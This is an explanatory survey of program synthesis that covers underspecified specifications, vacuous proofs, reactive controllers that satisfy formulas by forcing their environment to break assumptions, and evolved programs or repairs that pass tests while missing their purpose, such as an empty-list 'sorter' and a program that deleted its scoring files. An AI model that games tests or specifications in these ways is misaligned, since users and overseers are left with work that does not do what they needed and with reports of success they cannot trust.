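# Literal Specifications and Human Intent in Program Synthesis

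## What a specification says and what it leaves open

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. A person writes the statement, and software called a synthesizer searches for a program that meets it. A program can meet the statement exactly and still be useless to that person. Long Ouyang, a researcher who worked on this problem in the 2010s, gave the example of asking a synthesizer for a word that starts with the letter "a". The answer may be just "a", which is a word and starts with the right letter.

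The example comes from a project whose summary Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Democratizing Programming*, lists the award as $99,750. In the summary, Ouyang describes synthesizers as "truthful rather than helpful" because their answers meet the stated requirements and do nothing more. Davey's (2017) interview, *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, gives the example of a machine that answers "Can you pass the salt?" with "Yes" but doesn't pass it. People seldom make this mistake, because they also consider why a speaker chose those words, which linguists call pragmatic inference.

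Ouyang still thought well of synthesis, which lets people state what they want computed, whereas ordinary programming makes them spell out how to compute it. The slides for Ouyang's talk *Valid programming with pragmatic program synthesis* compare the two using a 15 per cent tip. Someone can write a loop that adds up the prices and multiplies the total by 0.15, or give two examples: for items at 90 and 10 the tip is 15, and for items at 50, 50 and 100 it is 30. Fifteen per cent of the total fits both examples, but so does 15 times one less than the number of items. That rule gives 15 for two items and 30 for three, but no tip on a single dish at 80.

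The slides call the missing quality "validity" and pair it with the question "Did I build the right system?" *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses the same wording and contrasts validity with verification, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Software engineers had long distinguished verification from what they call validation; lecture slides from UC Irvine take their definitions of both from a 1984 article by Boehm. Verification means checking a program against its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether the result is what anyone needed.

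Russell and colleagues illustrate the gap with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They add that no one can verify the requirement itself as they would a program, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

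### What goes in and what comes out

A compiler also turns a description into a program, but it applies fixed translation rules, while a synthesizer has to search for a way to do the task. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) treats this search as the main difference. The standard survey, *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), characterises any synthesizer by the kind of statement it accepts, the space of programs it covers and how it searches that space.

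The space of possible programs is often defined by a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task, such as rearranging text in a spreadsheet. This restriction makes the search feasible. It also limits the damage a program can do. If the language has no command for deleting files, no program written in it can delete one. Some synthesizers list candidate programs and check each one, some work backwards from the required output, and some translate the problem into equations for a solver. A language model writes code that is likely to follow the request, given the code and text it learned from.

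Users can state what they want in several forms. The table shows four of them for one task, finding the largest number in a list.

| Kind of statement | What the user might supply | A result that fits but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | "The result is at least as large as every element" | A huge number that is not in the list |
| Tests | Code that runs the program on three lists and checks the results | A program that stores the answers for those three lists |
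| Examples | 5, 3, 7 gives 7; 2, 9 gives 9 | The last element of the list |
| Instruction | "Return the largest number" | The number furthest from zero, so that −9 beats 4 |

Alonzo Church posed an early form of the problem in 1957, when he asked how to derive a circuit from mathematical requirements. From the late 1960s, researchers used theorem provers to extract programs from proofs. A complete formal specification was often as hard to write as the program, so many researchers switched to specifying programs with examples. The best-known result is FlashFill, a text-transforming feature that Microsoft shipped in Excel 2013. Language models have since made it practical to start from an ordinary sentence.

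Specifications that are easier for users to write tend to leave more out. Long formulas are hard to write, while examples and sentences are ambiguous. According to *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), a comparison of evolutionary methods with language models, expressing what the user wants is often the hardest part of synthesis. Gulwani and colleagues write that users often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer.

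### The set of consistent programs

The *intent* is what the user wants the program to do, including whatever the user did not mention or has not yet worked out. The *specification* is the statement that the system receives, which may be a formula, tests, examples, an instruction, or a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour, for example by the amount of dirt cleaned up). *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a formal specification as a representation of the intent in a formal language, which is a fair definition as long as the representation is understood to be possibly partial.

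A program is *consistent* with a specification if it meets everything the specification states. *Underspecification* occurs when programs that behave differently are all consistent with the same specification. Usually, the user would accept only a small fraction of the consistent programs in the synthesizer's language. *Literal satisfaction* here means that a program is consistent with the specification but does not do what the user intended.

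Underspecification does no harm when the user is equally happy with every program that fits the specification. A program can also satisfy a specification literally but miss the user's intent without any underspecification, if the specification states the wrong thing. The vacuum cleaner is an example, because its instruction named a bad quantity to maximise. More detail would have helped only if it replaced that quantity.

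A Boolean function of three inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2³ = 8 possible input combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Each distinct example fixes the output for one combination and halves the number of consistent functions, so four examples leave 2⁴ = 16. If the user had one particular function in mind, fifteen of those sixteen are wrong, but they all pass a check against the four examples. More examples don't solve the problem if the number of inputs also grows. With ten inputs there are 1,024 combinations, and a hundred distinct examples leave 2⁹²⁴ functions.

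Gulwani and colleagues write that FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs consistent with the single example that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and that most of them don't do what the user intended. For example, a program could print "Smith, J." on every row. For data-cleaning tasks in general, they report up to 10²⁰ consistent programs.

People sometimes give too few examples to identify the rule they mean. *Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings* (Ouyang, 2018) describes a participant who had to convey a rule for accepting or rejecting strings. The participant gave one string that fits the rule, "dogs", and one that does not, "cat". The intended rule was that the string must end in s, but the examples are also consistent with requiring four or more characters, an initial d, or an o.

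Nobody expects two examples to pin down a rule. Formulas are more deceptive, because a formula covers every input and can look complete when it is not. Suppose that a function receives a list of three digits and the specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, smallest first, with repeats allowed. An ordered list of three digits is a choice of three from ten with repetition, and there are

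C(10 + 3 − 1, 3) = C(12, 3) = 220

of those. On the input 3, 1, 2 the outputs 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 0 and 7, 8, 9 are equally acceptable. The formula does not fix the length of the output either, so the empty list passes too: it has no elements to be out of order (an evolved sorting program really did return one). Even among outputs of length three, the choices multiply over the 1,000 possible inputs to 220¹⁰⁰⁰ different behaviours, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Now add the requirement that the output hold the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. One output remains for every input.

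Teachers of programming know this case well. A lecture slide from the University of Washington, *Another classic mis-specification*, meets the ordering condition with a loop that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array, regardless of its original contents. In a course exercise, Appel (2013) has students replace a sorting routine with one that fills the array with zeros, then prove in the verification language Dafny that the replacement satisfies the specification. The proof succeeds, and the students then add the condition about the elements. According to the Washington slide, even this is not enough for a stable sort, which keeps items with equal keys in their original order. Swapping two equal numbers makes no visible difference, but a list of people sorted by age can come out in more than one acceptable order if two of them are 40.

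### When the proof succeeds anyway

Appel's exercise shows why a mathematical proof does not prevent this fault. A proof establishes that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification matches the intent. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications that language models wrote for the Rust verifier Verus, gives the extreme case in standard notation. {P} C {Q} means that whenever the input satisfies the precondition P and the program C finishes, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. Every program meets such a specification if Q is always true or P can never hold.

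Real mistakes are usually less complete than that. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for the same skill, a model had to specify that two numbers share no common divisor above 1. It wrote that they must not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In another case, from *VerusEval*, the specification required the returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the permitted set.

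Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, construct a "maximum" function whose specification allows any non-negative result. Given 5, 3 and 7, the function returns 0 and still passes verification. They also tested a system of their own in which language models write both the specification and the program. Among programs that passed the verifier, 11.48 per cent on one Rust benchmark and 14.82 per cent on another failed tests that the system had not seen while it worked. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, though Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test alone does not show that the specification is the cause.

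People also leave such gaps. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications. In a random sample of those that a language model had translated from one formal language to another, they found a handful that admitted trivial solutions. Some had lost content in translation, and others came from human authors whose specifications did not capture their own natural-language descriptions.

### Which program the search returns

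If many programs are consistent with the specification, the search method determines which one the user gets. A method that lists small expressions before large ones returns the shortest consistent program. A method that stops at its first success returns the first consistent program it reaches, and a method with a cost function returns the one that minimizes it. The program returned may not be the one the user would prefer.

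The three-input functions show how the shortest program can go wrong. Suppose that the user wants a majority vote, with output 1 when at least two of the inputs a, b and c are 1, and gives four examples:

- 000 gives 0
- 111 gives 1
- 110 gives 1
- 001 gives 0

The majority function is one of the sixteen that remain. In a language of "and", "or" and "not" it takes four operations: (a and b) or (c and (a or b)). But the expression "a" also fits the examples, with no operations at all. A fifth example, in which 100 gives 0, rules out "a", but "b" still fits. A sixth, in which 010 gives 0, rules out "b", but "a and b" still fits. After a seventh, in which 011 gives 1, "b and (a or c)" fits and is shorter than the majority function. With the examples in this order, a search that takes the shortest consistent program returns a wrong one until the user has filled in the entire table.

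Still, there are good reasons to prefer short programs. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) say that most specifications, especially those from end users, leave synthesis "radically ill-posed", and they list a preference for simpler programs among the usual remedies. This preference can be strong, as in Ouyang's system for string rules, which multiplies a rule's prior score by 0.0002 for each additional literal character. A longer rule therefore has to fit the examples far better to be chosen.

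Without a preference for, say, shorter programs, a synthesizer could just memorise its specification. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* (2025) describes synthesis from traces, which are recordings of the steps a program should take. A program that replays the recordings is always consistent with them, but it is probably not what the user wants, because it handles nothing new. This program grows as recordings are added, while a general rule that covers them all does not, so a preference for brevity helps the user get the general rule.

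The same preference for short programs works against the user when the formula is loose. A program needs no code for conditions the user forgot to state, and the shortest consistent program contains little beyond what the stated conditions require. If the formula requires only a word that starts with "a", the shortest answer is "a". If it requires only that the output be in order, filling the array with zeros is shorter than sorting it, and returning an empty list is shorter still. Constant answers like these soon fail against input-output examples, because different inputs call for different outputs, but they satisfy "the output is in order" for every input.

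A user may not notice that a specification leaves too much open. *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) compares this error with the opposite one. If the user requires too much, no program satisfies the specification, so the synthesizer fails and the user learns of the mistake at once. If the user requires too little, the synthesizer succeeds. The program may happen to be the right one, but the synthesizer might not choose it again when given the same specification or an extended one.

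One example is an arbiter, a controller that grants two clients access to a shared resource. The first requirement is that the two clients never have access at the same time. An arbiter that never grants access satisfies this requirement. It also satisfies the second, that there be no grants at the start. The third requires every request from the first client to lead to a grant at the next step. This rules out the arbiter that never grants access, but still allows one that ignores the second client forever.

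Finkbeiner and Torfah propose that a synthesizer return a skeleton along with the program. The skeleton marks each output at each point as necessarily true, necessarily false, or open. For the first version of the arbiter, every output is open, so the author can see that the specification does not determine who gets a grant at any given moment. The skeleton cannot show which open points matter, but it separates the outputs fixed by the specification from those left to the search, which the program alone does not reveal.

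### Changes that nobody mentioned

The sorting formulas relate an output to an input. Many programs also overwrite variables, edit records, delete files or send messages as they run. A specification of the result allows any of these changes unless it also states what must stay the same.

A procedure meant to deposit 50 in account 7 might have the postcondition that the account's new balance equals its old balance plus 50. A procedure that makes the deposit but also empties account 8 or erases the transaction log would satisfy this postcondition. Whoever writes the postcondition is likely to omit that account 8 is off limits, because no bank employee would need to be told.

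Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"...And Nothing Else Changes"*, trace the difficulty to the lack of a way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else". They connect it with the frame problem, the older puzzle in artificial intelligence of how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. The missing conditions can be written out by hand, but in the examples they give, the specifications then become long, cumbersome and hard to change. In the bank, each procedure would need conditions for the other accounts, the log, the customers' addresses and everything else the system stores, and adding a new kind of record would mean revising every procedure's specification.

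A blanket rule that everything unmentioned must stay fixed is shorter than a list of each thing that must not change, but it can forbid changes the program should make. For example, a bank deposit should probably add a line to the transaction log. The rule forbids this if the author forgot to list the log among the things that may change. Somebody still has to decide which changes to allow.

### Bugs and disobedience

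An ordinary bug violates the specification. Suppose the specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, but the program drops repeated values, so that 2, 2, 1 comes back as 1, 2. A test on that input exposes the fault, a verifier would reject the program, and the code needs to be fixed. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, however, a routine that fills the array with zeros satisfies it on every input. No test against that specification can expose the problem, so the specification has to be fixed first.

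A system disobeys when it could meet a requirement but does something else. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, language models had to supply programs together with proofs, and the checking software looked for known ways around the proof, such as the Lean keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A model that leaves "sorry" in place has not done what the task required, even if the file compiles. But if the empty list satisfies the specification, a model that returns the empty list with a sound proof has done everything the task required.

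Solar-Lezama argues that in practice, a good choice among the programs consistent with a partial specification can decide whether a system is useful at all. He is responding to the view that people who give such a specification "have no right to complain" about the program they get.

The line between what a specification settles and what it leaves open is sharpest when consistency can be calculated, as it can for formulas, tests and examples. With an instruction in ordinary language, somebody first has to decide what the instruction requires. For example, a logician can maintain that "a" satisfies a request for a word starting with "a", while a crossword setter who made that request would say that the answer was a mistake and plainly did not meet it.

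## Logical specifications satisfied by violating their assumptions

Reactive synthesis constructs controllers that run forever, unlike a sorting routine, which reads a list, returns another and stops. The two-client arbiter, for example, has to decide at every step who gets access. Synthesis starts from a logical formula that has to hold for everything the controller will ever read and output.

A controller's inputs come from its *environment*, which may be a set of clients, a pilot or another robot. Some environments make the task impossible. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe an arbiter that must eventually answer every request but may grant access only while an outside signal is on. If the signal stays off forever, no arbiter can meet both requirements. The specification's writer can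 fix this by assuming that the signal comes on again and again. The specification then has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", where the *assumptions* are about the environment and the *guarantees* are about the controller. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that a controller can enforce its guarantees, while the assumptions are only what the writer expects of the environment.

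Synthesizers treat the problem as an endless game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs makes the formula true, and the environment wins only by making it false. A strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct controller, and a specification that has one is *realizable*. To find a strategy, a synthesizer first computes the positions from which the system is sure to win.

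### What the implication allows

These formulas are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". "Always" (G) means at every step from now on, "eventually" (F) means now or at some later step, and "next" (X) means at the following step. "Always eventually" (GF) means infinitely often, so at every step the event is still to happen now or later. "No request until a grant", written with the operator W, forbids requests before the next grant, or forever if no grant comes.

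"Implies" has its ordinary logical meaning:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | "Assumptions imply guarantees" |
|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | true |
| hold | fail | false |
| fail | hold | true |
| fail | fail | true |

The last row is harmless when the system has no influence on the assumptions. Someone who promises a picnic if the weather is fine does not break the promise if it rains. But *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a football coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

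### A controller that never grants

Their first formal example does the same with requests (r) and grants (g):

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The environment must make infinitely many requests, and after each request it must not make another until it receives a grant. In return, the controller must answer every request with a grant at the next step. The obvious controller stores each request for one step and then grants it. We can now follow one run of a controller that never grants anything.

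1. At step 1 the environment makes a request, so a grant is due at step 2.
2. At step 2 no grant comes. The guarantee has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The environment has kept to its assumptions so far.
3. If the environment makes a second request, say at step 5, it breaks the assumption that it waits for a grant.
4. If it goes on waiting instead, it never makes another request, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming.

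Both continuations end in the last row of the table, so the formula is true. It is also true if the environment never makes a first request. The controller that never grants is therefore correct, and it is simpler than the one the author had in mind because it needs no memory. A controller that grants at every step is also correct and needs no memory, so the formula does not distinguish either controller from the one the author wanted.

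The verdict is even stranger when the environment waits. The client fails only in the infinite run, so someone who stopped the run after a million steps would have seen a client meeting its assumptions and an arbiter ignoring it.

An assumption can also fail when the controller did nothing to cause it. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes no more than about 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the assumption is false and any further behavior satisfies the formula, so the synthesized system may stop serving planes altogether. The synthesizer may use this freedom to make the circuit smaller. A better system would ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly.

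From such cases Bloem and colleagues derive four goals:

- *Be correct*: fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- *Don't be lazy*: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never give up*: if some environments can defeat the guarantees, still try to meet them against the others.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

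Standard synthesis meets only the first. The system that abandons all planes is lazy, and the arbiter that never grants is uncooperative. Standard synthesis gives up when no strategy wins against the worst case. The flight controller might handle far more than 100 planes as long as they do not all signal an emergency at once, but synthesis reports only that the specification is unrealizable.

An author could try to avoid this problem by requiring both the assumptions *and* the guarantees, but in the example that formula is unrealizable, since no arbiter can make its clients send requests. Bloem and colleagues concede that never granting may be the intended behaviour against a truly hostile environment. In a large design, though, the assumptions usually describe other components that the same engineers are building, so a component that meets its specification by making the others fail breaks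 the whole system.

### A stricter reading of "implies"

Many practical tools accept only a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its assumptions and guarantees can be conditions that must hold at the start, at every step (*safety*) or infinitely often (*liveness*). According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a language for writing such specifications, this covers most of the well-known specification patterns. Synthesis from full temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas GR(1) needs only singly exponential time. For an exponent of 10, a single exponential gives 2¹⁰, about a thousand, while a double exponential gives 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

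GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter interpretation of the implication, under which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The arbiter that never grants fails this requirement because it breaks its guarantee at step 2, before the environment has made any request out of turn.

A small change to the formula brings the arbiter back. Suppose that the guarantee asks for a grant eventually and not at the next step:

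(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

Never granting still violates the guarantee, but no longer at any particular step, since a grant might always come later. The environment is stuck as before, so the arbiter wins again. The GR(1) method provides the stricter reading with no extra work, but that reading protects only guarantees that have a deadline.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a practical case of this fault. One assumption was that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is stopped. Another was that the environment eventually responds. If the forklift had not left the station a step later, the synthesized controller stopped it forever, so the environment could never respond without violating the first assumption. The engineers could find this fault by inspecting the controller, but later versions were too large to inspect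 by hand.

A tool can instead check the specification for this danger. Klein and Pnueli called an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) tests for this by adding an unsatisfiable guarantee and solving the game again. The system can then win only from positions where it can force the environment to violate its assumptions.

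Ehlers and Raman try this check on two robots in a small grid. The specification assumes that when the robots stand next to each other and the first does not move, the second eventually will. The check finds positions where the first robot can pen the second in against the wall, so that it cannot move. They then rewrite the assumption so that it also counts as met in the top row. The specification stays realizable, and no such position remains. The check takes little computation, but it finds only opportunities to violate the assumption. The specification's author has to decide whether each one matters and how to reword the assumption.

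Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, build a similar condition into a method that computes missing assumptions. They require that some environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. Without this condition, a method could make an unrealizable specification realizable by assuming that the system's own output eventually goes high, and the system could then satisfy the new specification by keeping that output low. The condition is demanding, however, when two machines share a space and either could block the other.

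### Rewarding cooperation

Another repair changes what counts as a good solution. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by how much they achieve alone and how much freedom they leave the environment. The highest-ranked controllers enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees. Lower-ranked ones enforce the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, and always leave the environment some way to fulfil the assumptions. Those ranked lower still can enforce neither, but they and the environment could satisfy both together.

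Their example is an IT provider who promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, a new one will eventually arrive, or a technician will repair the old one and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way eventually clears. A provider who blocks the road forever and does nothing else fulfills the contract, because the assumption is then false. A provider who sends the technician and leaves the road alone does better, because the assumption can then hold. A provider who delivers new computers whether or not the blockades clear doesn't need the assumption.

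The synthesis procedure finds the highest level that the specification permits, and the controller moves up during operation if the environment's behaviour allows. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer present this as meeting all four goals, which no earlier method had done. The procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis from full temporal logic, so it loses the speed of GR(1).

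Some levels also have no natural order. Delivering new computers while blocking the road secures the guarantee, whereas sending the technician down an open road respects the assumption, and someone has to decide which is preferable. The ranking also treats all the assumptions as a single unit, so a controller that violates one of ten ranks no higher than one that violates all ten.

Quantitative synthesis uses numbers for the same purpose. The author assigns penalties to events, and the synthesizer looks for the correct controller with the lowest penalty. Penalizing every unrequested grant would count against the arbiter that grants at every step. For the overloaded flight controller, the author can count the steps at which assumptions and guarantees fail, and require that a small violation by the environment lead to only a small violation by the system.

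Counting steps works only for safety conditions. If a grant is due "eventually", there is no step at which to record its absence, and the stricter implication fails for the same reason. Most of these methods still optimise for the worst environment, so they may do less than they could in a friendly one. The costs are themselves a specification, as open to error as the vacuum cleaner's. In a 2014 review of these methods, Bloem and colleagues doubted that one number could express how desirable a system is.

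### Keeping the environment's goals within reach

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) leave the formula unchanged and restrict which strategies are allowed. They write that tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy "the letter of the specification but not its intent", and they demonstrate this with slugs, a GR(1) synthesizer.

A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of three columns and two rows, and the only way between the rows is through the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The obstacle is a second robot, which is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. Without that assumption, it could stay in the middle forever and make the task impossible. The sensible strategy is to let the obstacle pass, follow it through the middle, and do the same on the way back. The strategy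 that slugs produces instead waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then sends the robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

The standard algorithm ranks positions by progress towards the system's goals. It gives the same rank to positions where the robot can reach its goal and positions where the robot can keep the obstacle from reaching its goal, so the strategy does not distinguish between them. The new algorithm keeps a position only if some continuation still reaches the robot's goals. Majumdar and colleagues add the obstacle's goals to the robot's list when the robot could meet its own goals without the obstacle meeting its goals. The resulting strategies are *non-conflicting*, meaning that at every point in every run, the environment can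 still fulfil its liveness assumptions.

Adding a clause to the specification cannot achieve this effect, because a temporal formula is true or false of each run separately, while the new condition depends on the other runs that were still possible at each step.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
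| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every controller from the standard algorithm in these tests won by blocking the obstacle, so much of the new controllers' extra size comes from actually doing the task. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that nothing could block it, the standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the new controller. The worst-case running time grows at the same rate for both algorithms in their usual form, which handles whole sets of positions at once.

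The method assumes the environment is flexible enough to use whatever path the controller leaves open. If the obstacle had to return to the lower left to recharge before going up, the new strategy could still block it. The method also covers only GR(1) specifications. It adds no requirements for how a controller should behave when the environment breaks an assumption on its own, so it does not help the planes.

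The problem still occurs. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors for tasks that included fetching groceries in simulation and flying a quadcopter. When the rules for retrying failed actions were written one way, some strategies met the specification but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software checks for well-separation before synthesis and audits the finished strategy, and it does not build a controller if the audit confirms such a cycle. This catches the failure but does not supply a better strategy, and it works only because the designer has specified the goal for the audit.

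### Formulas that hold for an uninteresting reason

*Vacuity checking* looks for parts of a formula that don't affect whether it holds. The checker replaces a part with something more demanding and tests the formula again. For the arbiter that never grants, the formula still holds when the guarantee is replaced with a statement that is always false, so the guarantee did not affect the result.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a less obvious case, in which an arbiter must never grant access to two clients at once and must eventually answer every request. One solution gives the clients alternate turns without reading their requests. This solution also satisfies the stronger requirement that each client receive infinitely many grants, requested or not, which shows that the requests had no effect. Whether this is a fault depends on what the specifier intended, since taking turns is a good way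 to share some resources.

To tie the grants to the requests, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing "a request implies an eventual grant" to "a request if and only if an eventual grant" at every step, but no arbiter can satisfy the new formula. If a client makes no request at step 1, the formula forbids any grant to that client from then on. If the client then makes a request at step 2, the formula also requires a grant. The mistake shows how hard these formulas are to write, even for specialists correcting a two-client example.

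Vacuity checks can run on a finished controller or guide synthesis toward controllers for which every part of the specification matters. The checks cannot find a missing requirement, such as which client goes first when both ask together. Kress-Gazit and Torfah conclude that nobody can formally define the completeness of a specification, because it depends on what the user intends.

### Formulas written by language models

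Language models have recently become better than dedicated tools at finding circuits that satisfy a logical specification. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote circuits for the 1,586 problems of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, while a model checker tested each circuit against the formula and returned counterexamples. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 problems, and the competition's winner solved 1,297. Because the checker tests circuits only against the formula, it would still accept the arbiter that never grants a request.

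The same researchers wrote English descriptions of 57 hard specifications and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn them back into temporal logic. On average over three runs, about 9 of the formulas were provably equivalent to the originals and about 9 provably different. Another 13 or so still contained syntax errors after three attempts, and the comparison ran out of time on the remaining 26. The formulas that differed from the originals were not always wrong, because the English was sometimes ambiguous.

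The model then built circuits from its own formulas. About 34 of the 57 circuits were proven correct against the model's formula, but only about 26 of those were also proven correct against the researchers' original specification. Going straight from English to a circuit worked about as well, with roughly 32 circuits meeting the original specification, compared with 30 by way of a formula. An engineer can at least read and correct the formula before anyone builds the circuit.

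## Evolved programs and automatic repairs that pass the tests and miss the purpose

Few working programs come with a logical formula, but most come with tests, which can serve as the specification instead. *Genetic programming* is a way of searching for a program that passes the tests. It resembles animal breeding and works as a loop:

1. Start with a population of programs, often random variants of an existing one.
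2. Run each program on the tests and give it a score, called its *fitness*, such as the number of tests it passes.
3. Favour the programs with higher scores and drop most of the others.
4. Make new programs from the survivors by changing bits of code or combining pieces of two programs, then return to step 2.

The loop ends when a program passes every test or time runs out. The method is attractive because nobody has to work out how to do the task. But the score is the only information the search gets about the program's purpose, so naming a function "sort" has no effect on which programs survive.

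GenProg applies this loop to repairing faulty C programs. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. According to *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a 2015 evaluation by Smith, Barr and colleagues, GenProg picks out statements that run during the failing tests, then deletes code there or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. The copying relies on the observation that programs are repetitive, so a programmer who made a mistake in one place has often written the same thing correctly elsewhere.

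### An empty list and a missing file

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order but did not compare them with the input, the same omission that allowed 220 sorted outputs for a list of three digits. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

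A small example shows why a search might end up there. Suppose a faulty routine makes a single pass through the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and leaves 1, 2, 3 alone, but it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. With those three inputs as tests, it scores two out of three. A routine that repeats the pass until nothing moves scores three, but so does one that returns an empty list, so the scores don't favour the working routine. The search may also find the empty-list routine more easily. If the program already has a line that returns an empty list when the input is empty, the search only has to copy that line to the top of the routine.

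In other experiments with evolved repairs, researchers stored the ideal outputs in text files and rewarded programs for getting close to them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and nothing in the scoring required programs to leave other files alone. The scoring code gave full marks when the target files were missing, so that program and all its peers scored perfectly.

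Lehman and colleagues describe the remedies only in general terms. In each case the researchers changed the fitness function or disallowed certain behaviour, and eventually got working programs. The test for the sorting program should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. For the deleted files, the scoring code could count a missing file as a failure, or the researchers could block the programs from accessing the files.

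A new score can also reward unintended behaviour. Peter Krcah, another contributor, evolved simulated creatures to jump and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

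Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes are evidence that such failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

### How often a passing repair is wrong

A *patch* is a change to a program's code. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if the patched program passes all the supplied tests, and *correct* if it removes the fault for every input, tested or not. An *overfitting patch* is plausible but not correct. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new data.

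GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined those patches and those from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes the same kinds of change as GenProg but chooses them at random, while AE tries changes in a fixed order. The researchers also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, makes an "if" always take the same branch, or inserts an early return into a function.

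| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from the first column to the second came from the scripts that ran the tests. Some of them checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that it finished normally, so a patched program could print anything and still pass. The drop from the second column to the third is due to overfitting. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the remaining defect.

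Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. If the only failing test exercises a feature that the other tests barely cover, removing the feature can make all the tests pass. Some of the patches removed desirable functions, and others introduced security holes such as buffer overflows. Kali, which cannot add any logic, serves as a control. It found at least as many correct patches as the three other systems, so their success on the tests was no evidence that they could repair a program's logic.

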